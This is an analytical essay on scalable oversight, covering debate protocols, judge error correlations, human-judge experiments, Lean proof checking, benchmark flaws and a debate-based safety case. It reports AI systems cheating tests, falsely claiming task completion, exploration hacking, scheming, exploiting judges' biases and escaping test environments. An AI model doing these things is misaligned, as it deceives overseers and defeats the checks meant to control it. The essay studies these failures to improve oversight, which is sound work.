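In a debate about the contract, the lawyer may read only passage 612, and the verdict then depends on her answer. The simplest theorems define the right answer as whatever she would say, so she cannot be wrong. But the client wants a contract that protects him, and lawyers sometimes approve clauses that don't. If people can make mistakes, the theorems hold only if people answer small questions correctly often enough and a prover cannot seek out the questions they get wrong.

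Suppose two lawyers each approve 5 percent of bad clauses, so they would get the same score on a test of randomly chosen bad clauses. The first makes mistakes when she is tired, which could happen with any clause, so a liar whose case depends on a bad clause gets it past her about once in 20 attempts. The second misses every flaw hidden in a cross-reference, and 5 percent of bad clauses have their flaw there. A liar who knows this can put the flaw in a cross-reference and succeed every time.

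### What repetition can fix

A developer can reduce the errors of tired lawyers by asking several and going with the majority. If each independently misses a bad clause 5 percent of the time, a majority of three will miss it 0.7 percent of the time, and a majority of five about 0.1 percent. But if the lawyers all overlook cross-references, even a panel of five hundred will approve a clause that is bad because of one.

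Most panels fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose K judges each err with probability e, and their errors have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The variance of the panel's error, as given in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small AI models as judges, is

(1/K) · e(1 − e) · [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

The value of a panel of K judges depends on ρ, the correlation between any two judges' errors. When ρ = 0, the variance of the panel's average error shrinks toward zero as the panel grows, but when ρ = 1, extra judges change nothing. In between, the panel is worth K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent judges, which never exceeds 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.5, for example, no panel is worth more than two independent judges.

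AI judges are close to the worst case, in which they all make the same errors. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked copies of one small model to vote on which of two answers was better, and found error correlations above 0.94. One vote was right 46.3 percent of the time, three votes 47.5 percent and five votes 48.2 percent. The extra votes changed accuracy little because they were so alike. Five independent votes would have lowered it to about 43 percent, since a single vote was already worse than a coin toss. Mixing different models helped less than independence would predict, and in *SLMJury* the best of ten three-model panels beat the best single model by only 0.06 percentage points.

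People probably differ from one another more than copies of a model do. But everyone on a jury reads the same debate, so a misleading argument reaches all of them.

### An allowance for errors in unknown places

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) tried to build shared errors into the theory. He models the human as a function H that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers, because people are not perfectly consistent. The written program M, which consults the human, can average out random noise by asking often enough. If H is systematically wrong about something, M has to reach its conclusion through different questions.

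Irving thinks this is a lot to ask of M. He therefore starts with an ordinary program that would be safe if people made no mistakes, or only random ones, and adds an assumption. For questions x drawn from some distribution μ,

Pr[H answers x wrongly] ≤ ε.

Nobody has to know where the human's errors are. To guard against them, Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions, with a total share of at most ε under μ. Whenever the debate consults the human on a marked question, Bob may replace the answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still works under every such set of changes.

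For example, suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a conclusion, μ gives each paper equal weight, and ε is 0.1, so Bob can change nine answers. If 66 papers support the conclusion, at least 57 answers remain in her favour, and Alice wins. If only 55 do, he can leave her with 46, and she loses although her claim is true. She also loses every debate about whether all 1,024 passages of a contract are acceptable, because Bob needs to change only one answer.

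Bob's rule covers far too many questions to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, who has seen the question under debate. The judge asks Cliff whether he would reject a given answer, then resets him after each query, as in cross-examination. Asking him about random questions from μ shows whether he stays within his allowance. Irving acknowledges that Cliff might have to work out a great deal in advance, and he is unsure what the protocol guarantees for debaters with limited computing power.

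It also matters a great deal whether μ covers the questions people normally face or the ones trained debaters bring to the judge. Irving points out that debaters might concentrate on questions so strange that most of them fall within the small fraction people get wrong. Suppose people err on 1 percent of ordinary questions, and the debate consists almost entirely of questions from that 1 percent. If Bob may change 1 percent of the answers given in debates, he can't correct nearly enough of them. If he may change the answers to 1 percent of ordinary questions, he can change every answer in the debate, including any that are right.

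The computer scientist Wei Dai raised a version of this problem in the discussion of the post. He replaced the human with an imaginary oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Because ε is a share of all programs, and the answers that bear on the one program under debate are a tiny share of the total, Bob can rewrite all of those answers. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. Dai asked whether Bob chooses his rule after seeing the question, which he does in the protocol with Cliff.

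Dai also asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the questions people would face have no known answers. Irving replied that spending more, for instance on teams of experts with plenty of time, can in some cases produce more accurate answers. Comparing these with ordinary answers gives some idea of ε, provided one knows μ, which is hard. Otherwise, he would set ε by how much useful work the protocol still allows. He didn't address the example of the halting oracle.

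Dai's objection is strong because a week-long expert review would reveal a hurried lawyer's errors but not those the experts share with her. Setting ε by how much error is acceptable in the work determines how many errors the protocol tolerates, but doesn't measure how many errors people make. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought the model too simple because error rates depend on the person, the task, and whether the person is tired or rushed. He added that manipulation pushes errors in a predictable direction, the one a prover would want.

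### Debates with human judges

Early experiments gave mixed results, according to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022 Parrish and others found that short debates about a story didn't help judges who lacked full access to the text. In 2023 Michael and others found that debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also found an advantage for debate, and its human judges did better than its AI judges. In both studies where debate helped, the debaters could read the story and the judges couldn't, so debate gave the judges some of the missing text as well as arguments. When Kenton and others gave AI judges the same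 information as the debaters in 2024, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 members of the public as judges of debates that did not involve a hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general subject. Someone who believes that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, for instance, will tend to think that US policy in the 1970s supported exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate with three short turns per side, and chose again.

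Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 percent to 57.6 percent after the debate. When judges instead questioned a single adviser, their accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent and they became more confident. In another condition, judges read a debate on one topic and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

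The improvement after debate is real progress for people who started out misinformed, but it is easy to overestimate. The judges began below 50 percent, so they would have gained nearly nine points by tossing a coin. They went from 38 right answers out of 92 to 53, and a fair coin gets at least 53 right about 9 percent of the time. The group that consulted a single adviser began at about 50 percent, so coin tosses would not have raised its score. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts in each field verify them.

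They then combined the judges' answers into group decisions. After the debate, a simple majority vote was right 62.5 percent of the time, and a vote weighted by each judge's stated confidence was right 65.3 percent of the time, up from 45.8 percent before it. The debate accounts for most of this rise, since individual judges in the same data were right 61.3 percent of the time after reading it. At that individual accuracy, a group would need about 100 judges with independent errors to reduce its error to 1 percent. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other didn't help. Their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent.

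Judges' confidence predicted accuracy better than discussion did. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, though they made up only 27.6 percent of the total. A developer could act only on confident verdicts and leave the other questions open, but one in four of those verdicts would still be wrong, and a debater trained against the judge would learn to make the judge confident as well as win the judge's agreement.

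Carro and colleagues also ran the debates with AI judges. The results ranged from a significant gain for GPT-5.2 (84.9 to 90.4 percent) to a steep loss for the small open model Gemma-3-4B (72.3 to 47.5 percent). Enlarging a panel from three to seven AI judges made no reliable difference. In single-model panels of seven, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 percent of the time. When the panel mixed models and personas, they gave up a right answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time. This supports using varied judges, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

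### Winning on style

The debaters in that experiment argued for assigned statements and made no special effort to exploit the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated debates about four detective stories, with one AI debater accusing the culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side tried to exploit the judge with one of four techniques: repeating an early claim to anchor the judge's view, writing at greater length, using professional-sounding jargon, or arguing with logical fallacies. The honest side used these techniques as often as the dishonest side did. Each of 369 people judged a single debate.

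The techniques made judges 8.6 percentage points more likely, on average, to rule for the side using them (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows an overall effect but not which techniques cause it.

Liu and colleagues had first screened the debates on six AI judges, keeping a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one judge toward the manipulated side and none away. The 8.6 points may therefore overstate what the techniques achieve without selection. But training also selects for whatever moves the judge, and it can repeat that selection many thousands of times.

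A more important limitation is that the other side's speeches still answered the original arguments rather than the manipulated versions. In a real debate, an opponent could point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. The study therefore measures how much rhetoric affects people when nobody exposes it, and exposure might help. The 30 percent of participants who correctly identified the manipulated side sided with it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others. This comparison is only suggestive, because people who notice manipulation may be better judges anyway. Still, some people seem to discount the technique once they see it, which bears on whether the verdict reflects the judge's own standard.

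Judges were also right 63 percent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order. But the honest side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the difference could equally come from the first two being easier.

An AI debater might have advantages over its judge besides rhetoric. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat, and AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional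 canvassers, measured against a neutral chat.

The AI systems' advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to the debaters' message length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than coached debaters. Word limits, like the one that restrained the critic in Google DeepMind's debate training, may therefore protect human judges too.

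Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. If judges respond this way in a debate, stating the truth gives the honest side no advantage by itself, and it has to rely on refuting the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this, because nobody in their conversations argued the opposite case and opinions about policy can't be scored as correct or incorrect. Among the people they contacted again, typically ten months later, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That drop matters for elections, but it wouldn't help in a debate, where the judge gives a verdict immediately.

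### Trusting the machine

A human judge may also agree with an AI system because it is usually right. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes, can keep the judge from noticing the system's errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. Participants could question an early OpenAI chat model, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". When asked directly, the model answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

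After the conversations, people were right 71 percent of the time, compared with the 75 percent they would have scored by always accepting the model's original answer. Half of the participants had first read arguments from the model for both possible answers, which is close to a debate with one turn per side. Reading these arguments didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis it helped on the questions the model got wrong.

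Those questions matter most for oversight. Each of the 192 people had one, and 72 reached the right answer. In 20 of these cases, the model itself switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught the model in contradictions or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that catching contradictions would be much less effective against a model that lies competently or is consistently mistaken.

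In a second experiment, 106 freelancers each researched 48 such questions online for about 20 minutes per question, after seeing answers from GPT-4 that were right 75 percent of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The freelancers were right 73 percent of the time with the list and 74 percent without it, so neither group did better than the model. Recchia and colleagues report in the version published in 2026 that the freelancers became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

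Earlier work had been more encouraging. In 2022 Bowman and others found that people who could question a language model did better than people alone or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. They suggest that the simple strategy of answering when you know and otherwise accepting what the model says would explain much of the success.

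Suppose a person knows 20 percent of the answers, and the model is right about 75 percent of the rest. Together they score 80 percent without anyone checking the model's answers. If the model improves to 99 percent, the person adds only 0.2 points and has no way to find most of the remaining errors. Human knowledge is useful as long as the model lacks it, but a soundness theorem is meant for a verifier without that advantage. Recchia and colleagues caution that their null results apply to the simple methods they tested and imply little about scalable oversight in general.

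### Error rates and soundness

The loosest standard soundness bound allows a verifier to accept a false claim up to one time in three. Most error rates in these experiments are higher.

| Setting | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| Interactive proof, any false claim and any prover | At most 33.3% per run |
| One human judge after a debate, Carro and colleagues | 42.4% |
| Confidence-weighted vote after a debate, Carro and colleagues | 34.7% |
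| The most confident human judges, Carro and colleagues | 25% |
| People questioning a model whose original answer was wrong, Recchia and colleagues | About 62% |

The 25 percent in the table is lower than the bound but doesn't meet it, because soundness limits the worst case and the experiments measured an average. The researchers chose the claims, and the model that argued them wasn't searching for the judge's weak points. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their results.

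Voting can widen the gap between judges' average and worst-case accuracy. Suppose judges are right 95 percent of the time on each of nine questions and 10 percent of the time on a tenth, for an average of 86.5 percent. If 101 judges vote independently on each question, the majority is almost certainly right on the first nine and wrong on the tenth. The average rises to about 90 percent, but a liar who can choose the tenth question now succeeds almost every time instead of nine times in ten. In an interactive proof, each run has an error probability of at most 1/3 on every claim, so repetition makes errors less likely on all of them.

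A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, such as by rejecting a faulty program because of a mistake that isn't there. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note in *FindTheFlaws* that most researchers check whether a judge rejects a flawed solution, but seldom whether the judge found the actual flaw. Their collection of solutions includes expert notes on each error, so researchers can check both. Some of the critiques of computer programs in the collection reach the right verdict for the wrong reason.

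The comparison is unfair to debate in one respect, because the people in these experiments had a harder task than the person judging a doubly-efficient debate. That person answers one small question at the end, such as whether a single clause is acceptable. The participants had to decide the whole dispute after reading a few hundred words from debaters with no training in the game. Their poor verdicts don't refute a theorem about small questions, but they do count against expecting people to decide well when simply shown both sides.

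In a test closer to the theorems, researchers would train two debaters, collect the final questions they bring to the judge, and compare people's ordinary answers with those of experts who have a week for each question. This would estimate Irving's ε on those questions, but it would miss any errors the experts also make. The researchers would have to repeat the test after any further training of the debaters.

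## How far does AI-aided evaluation in practice resemble an interactive proof?

People misjudge debates often enough that developers use a program as the judge wherever they can. For some mathematics, the program is almost an ideal verifier. For software, it runs a set of tests, which work reliably but may test the wrong thing. No program can judge a research plan or decide whether an AI system is safe to release, so people make these judgments with AI help, and this kind of evaluation least resembles an interactive proof.

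### A program that checks proofs

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel checks them by applying a short list of logical rules, which are the same however long the proof is. If a proof concludes B because A is true and A implies B, the kernel checks the proof of A, checks the proof of "A implies B", and confirms that both refer to the same A. It works back in this way to Lean's axioms, the few principles that need no proof.

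The Lean kernel examines only the finished proof, so the proof's origin doesn't matter. An AI system may have found it after thousands of failed attempts, using search programs full of bugs. Soundness therefore holds against every prover, and because the kernel uses no randomness, there is no error probability to reduce by repetition. In complexity terms, though, a Lean proof is a written certificate of the kind that defines NP. The kernel must check every step, so it doesn't get the saving in computation that sum-check gives a verifier.

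Anyone who relies on the kernel has to trust its code and the computer that runs it. As Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) explain in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, a proof counts as valid if the file compiles, doesn't use the keyword "sorry" and adds no axioms. The keyword marks a gap that the programmer means to fill later. An extra axiom can do more damage, because someone could add the claim itself as an axiom and prove it in one line. A Lean file can also run its own commands while it compiles, so it is safer to have a separate program recheck a proof from an untrusted source. Software can do all these checks, but it can't confirm that the formal statement means what people intended.

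### A true statement that nobody wanted

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone tries to state that there are infinitely many, and writes the plausible-looking "For every natural number n there is a p such that, if p is greater than n, then p and p + 2 are both prime." Choosing p = 0 always satisfies this, because zero is never greater than n and so the condition after "if" is never met. Lean's kernel would correctly accept a very short proof, since the statement as written is true. The correct version requires that p be greater than n *and* that p and p + 2 both be prime.

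People therefore have to check the statement, even if they leave the proof to the kernel. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization, for example, reviewers check each new problem carefully, while a program called comparator checks the solutions. *Formalization of Erdős problems* describes a project in which volunteers formalize the statements of many problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but generally not their solutions. When a statement is formalized before anyone tries to prove it, a prover can't adjust it to suit the proof it has found.

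AI companies don't always separate the prover from the writer of the formal claim. OpenAI released ten mathematical results in August 2026, and according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model that found the arguments also formalized them. The kernel's guarantee is just as strong in this case, but readers have more reason to examine the claim because the prover helped write it.

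### The October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts about 372 mathematical problems, all produced by an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that about 42 percent of the results, roughly 156 of the 372, have a complete formal proof. Four days after publication, they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

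The rest need expert readers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised another fourteen, some to repair proofs or correct claims. Lean's kernel would have rejected a formal version of the faulty argument. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he is concerned about the proofs that Lean has not verified.

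Expert reading is slow. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI wrote of an earlier set of proof attempts that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review". The average October result took the model the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and told *New Scientist* that seven seemed relevant and only one was formally verified.

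Formal checking can save a reader a lot of work. One of the manuscripts is a 199-page argument that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging it. A reader who knows the subject and Lean can check those nine lines and leave the proof to the kernel. Few things in practice come closer to a weak verifier checking a strong prover. A result about objects that Mathlib doesn't yet define would take longer, since the reader would also have to check the new definitions.

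Even a perfect certificate doesn't show who chose the question. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, and Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the ones it failed to solve. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions the model answered, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, people can still rely on the proofs, but the model has partly decided which questions get studied.

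The prover also has to show its proof to the verifier. OpenAI later announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in physics. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Other mathematicians can't check the proof until OpenAI releases it.

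### A correct theorem and an unchecked paper

A formal proof can also be right while the paper it accompanies is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with the statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof and asked for the same argument in Lean. The faulty proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, although the original expression equals 1 there. ChatGPT wrote a Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. A user who saw only that the file compiled might think the original argument was sound.

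They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI published a paper and Lean code in September 2026. At one point the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean code uses m + 5, which gives a weaker bound. Elsewhere the code and the paper prove different bounds by different arguments.

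These mismatches are in intermediate steps, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Readers can rely on the code to know whether the formal theorem is true, but not if they want to use the paper's stronger bound in other work, because the kernel never checked that bound.

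Bastounis and colleagues think this happens because an AI system keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it, which gives the system a reason to replace a faulty argument. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, a problem that no program can solve. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often translations of real papers go wrong. In at least two cases, the discrepancies were easier to find. Asked about each of the two bounds, GPT-6 Astra took a little over three minutes to point out differences between the paper and the code. Bastounis and colleagues then had to check them by hand, a division of labor much like the one between Bob and the judge in a debate.

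### When the tests are wrong

Most software has no formal statement of what it should do, so developers rely on tests instead. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 problems taken from real software projects. A model edits the code to fix each problem, then a program runs tests that the model hasn't seen. The procedure is reliable because the tests run the same way every time, for every model, but whoever wrote the tests decided what counts as a fix.

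OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and a harder benchmark of the same kind, SWE-bench Pro, during the same year. In SWE-bench Verified, it examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 82 of these (59.4 percent), or about 16 percent of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A test might require a function name that the problem description never mentions.

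In an interactive proof, this would be a failure of completeness, because the verifier rejects a prover that did what was asked. It also makes high scores harder to interpret. A model that scores well above 84 percent must have passed some of the flawed tests. It may have guessed what they required or reproduced the original fix from its training data, since OpenAI also found that leading models' training data included some of the problems. Running the tests again would give the same misleading score.

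Tests can also accept a program that doesn't do its job. Soundness would require every incorrect program to fail, but a test suite tries only some inputs, and a program could recognize those and return the expected answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites results on coding tasks designed to be impossible, where any pass is a false acceptance. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29 percent of samples. These rates don't apply to ordinary programming, because models have less reason to cheat when they can solve the problem. But they suggest that cheating is most common on problems models can't solve, where people most need the test to be sound.

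Even after evaluators detect cheating, they have to decide how to score it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR doesn't consider these figures robust.

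How evaluators score cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that would take a person 20 hours. It succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 20 and fails in 40. If evaluators count cheating as failure, the model's success rate is 40 percent and its time horizon is below 20 hours. If they leave out the cheating attempts, the rate is 50 percent (40 of 80) and the horizon is exactly 20 hours. If they count cheating as success, the rate is 60 percent and the horizon is longer than 20 hours.

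The right rule depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An employer who needs working software should count cheating as failure. Someone who wants to know what the model could do if it didn't cheat may prefer to leave those attempts out or run them again. METR has authority over the standard because it can choose the rule and report several results. But a reader who sees only one of the three numbers unknowingly accepts someone else's choice of rule.

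### A safety case built on debate

For open-ended work, even the tests are missing. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The system in their sketch is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate to be honest. The case rests on four claims:

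1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the game means that the agent is mostly honest.
3. The agent won't become much less honest while in use.
4. The company uses the agent where it can tolerate some errors.

The theorems about debate are mainly relevant to the second claim, and they support it only if human judgments are good enough and the honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument.

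The first claim is about training. Even when a winning honest strategy provably exists, training can reward it only after the agent tries it. If the agent would try a certain honest argument once in a million debates, and the developer runs 100,000 debates, the chance that the argument appears at all is less than 10 percent. An agent could also avoid such arguments on purpose to keep training from changing its behavior, which researchers call exploration hacking. The sketch therefore requires guarantees that the agent explores enough, which soundness in an interactive proof does not require.

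The third claim requires the agent to stay honest after release. Buhl and colleagues propose keeping the questions it receives then similar to those in training, and continuing to train it on the new ones. Restricting the questions limits the agent's usefulness, because people want a highly capable research agent partly for questions that nobody has considered before. Human judges may be least reliable on those questions. Declining them may keep the protocol safe, but a company could be tempted by a competing system that answers them.

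"Mostly honest" is also a much weaker guarantee than soundness. An agent that is honest in 99.9 percent of 10,000 answers still gives ten dishonest ones, and it may give them where they do the most harm. The fourth claim therefore restricts the agent to settings where ten bad answers couldn't cause a disaster. Routine experiments could meet this condition because later work can correct their mistakes, but a setting where one answer could persuade the company to release a dangerous model would not.

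Buhl and colleagues present the sketch as a list of research problems to solve, and it is useful as one. It shows that a safety case can fail even if every theorem about debate is correct. The authority of the human verdict also depends on the company, because the fourth claim requires the company to keep the agent out of high-stakes work, which no protocol can force it to do.

### Ten papers with one assumption

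Buhl, Pfau and Irving, who worked on the sketch, later joined Aleksandr Bowkis in arguing that debate has a further gap. They consider a developer that uses AI agents to research whether the next agent is safe. The agents' research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. This assessment might combine hundreds of experiments, and it can be badly wrong even if none of them contains a mistake.

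Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers, each offering evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. If each paper had an independent 20 percent chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten were misleading would be about one in ten million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and all ten papers are misleading when it is, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least 10 percent.

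A reviewer who compares the papers two at a time may not notice that their failures depend on one another. For example, two studies might each fail half the time, independently of each other, while a third fails exactly when the first two both fail or both hold up. Any two of these studies are independent, but all three fail together a quarter of the time, twice as often as they would if all three were independent. Bowkis and colleagues point out that such dependencies can also change suddenly, for instance if the next agent gains an ability that many experiments relied on it not having.

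Human researchers also share assumptions, but the problem may be worse with AI agents. Copies of one model share training data and may repeat each other's mistakes. Training on human approval tends to leave in place the errors that reviewers miss. Agents may also make errors that a person would hardly think to look for. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

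In a debate, checking one disputed step is enough when the conclusion follows from the steps, as with the contract. A safety assessment combines probabilities, and it may combine them wrongly even if every paper that Bob might attack is correct. Bob could object that the papers share an assumption, but if he is a copy of the agent that wrote them, he might not notice it. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing protocols are not appropriate for evaluating such assessments.

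One remedy is to rely on a few key papers that people can examine closely, but if an agent selects those papers, people have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent instead produce a few new pieces of research that capture what the whole collection found. A second agent would try to predict the collection's conclusions from those pieces alone, and the pieces would be scored by how well it did. They also propose an experiment in which one team hides errors in a body of research and another team tries to find them with AI help.

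Their argument is conceptual, so it doesn't establish how large these correlations are. The October manuscripts give a small example of how results can fail together. One sign error invalidated three papers, and the release's proof about which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new results that nobody had confirmed. Mathematicians could trace these connections because the papers state what they rely on. Research on AI safety often relies on unwritten assumptions, which makes such connections harder to trace.

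### Outside the message channel

*Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error* (Voss, 2026) reports that in 2026 AI agents under test acted outside the channel their evaluators had provided, including agents at Google that reached the live internet from test environments. Soundness doesn't cover such actions. An agent that can alter the scoring program doesn't need to convince the verifier, so evaluators have to secure the test environment before they can rely on any verdict.

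The table compares the assumptions behind interactive proofs with these three kinds of evaluation.

| Assumption | Machine-checked mathematics | Tests and benchmarks | Open-ended work judged with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is exact and is the one people care about | Exact once formalized; a person must check that it says what was meant | "Passes the tests" is exact, but the tests may not match the task | Usually neither exact nor complete |
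| The verifier follows its procedure | Yes, unless the kernel or computer has a fault | Yes, but people choose how to score cheating | People and AI judges make systematic mistakes |
| Soundness covers every prover | Yes, for the formal statement | No; a program can pass without doing its job | No; the safety case depends on how training went |
| Repeating the check reduces errors | No need to repeat it | No; a flawed test fails in the same way each time | Only as far as errors are independent, and AI-produced evidence may share many |
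| The prover can act only by sending messages | Yes, if a separate program rechecks the finished proof | Only if the agent can't get out of the test environment or alter the scoring | Only if the agent has no other way to affect the evidence or the judges |
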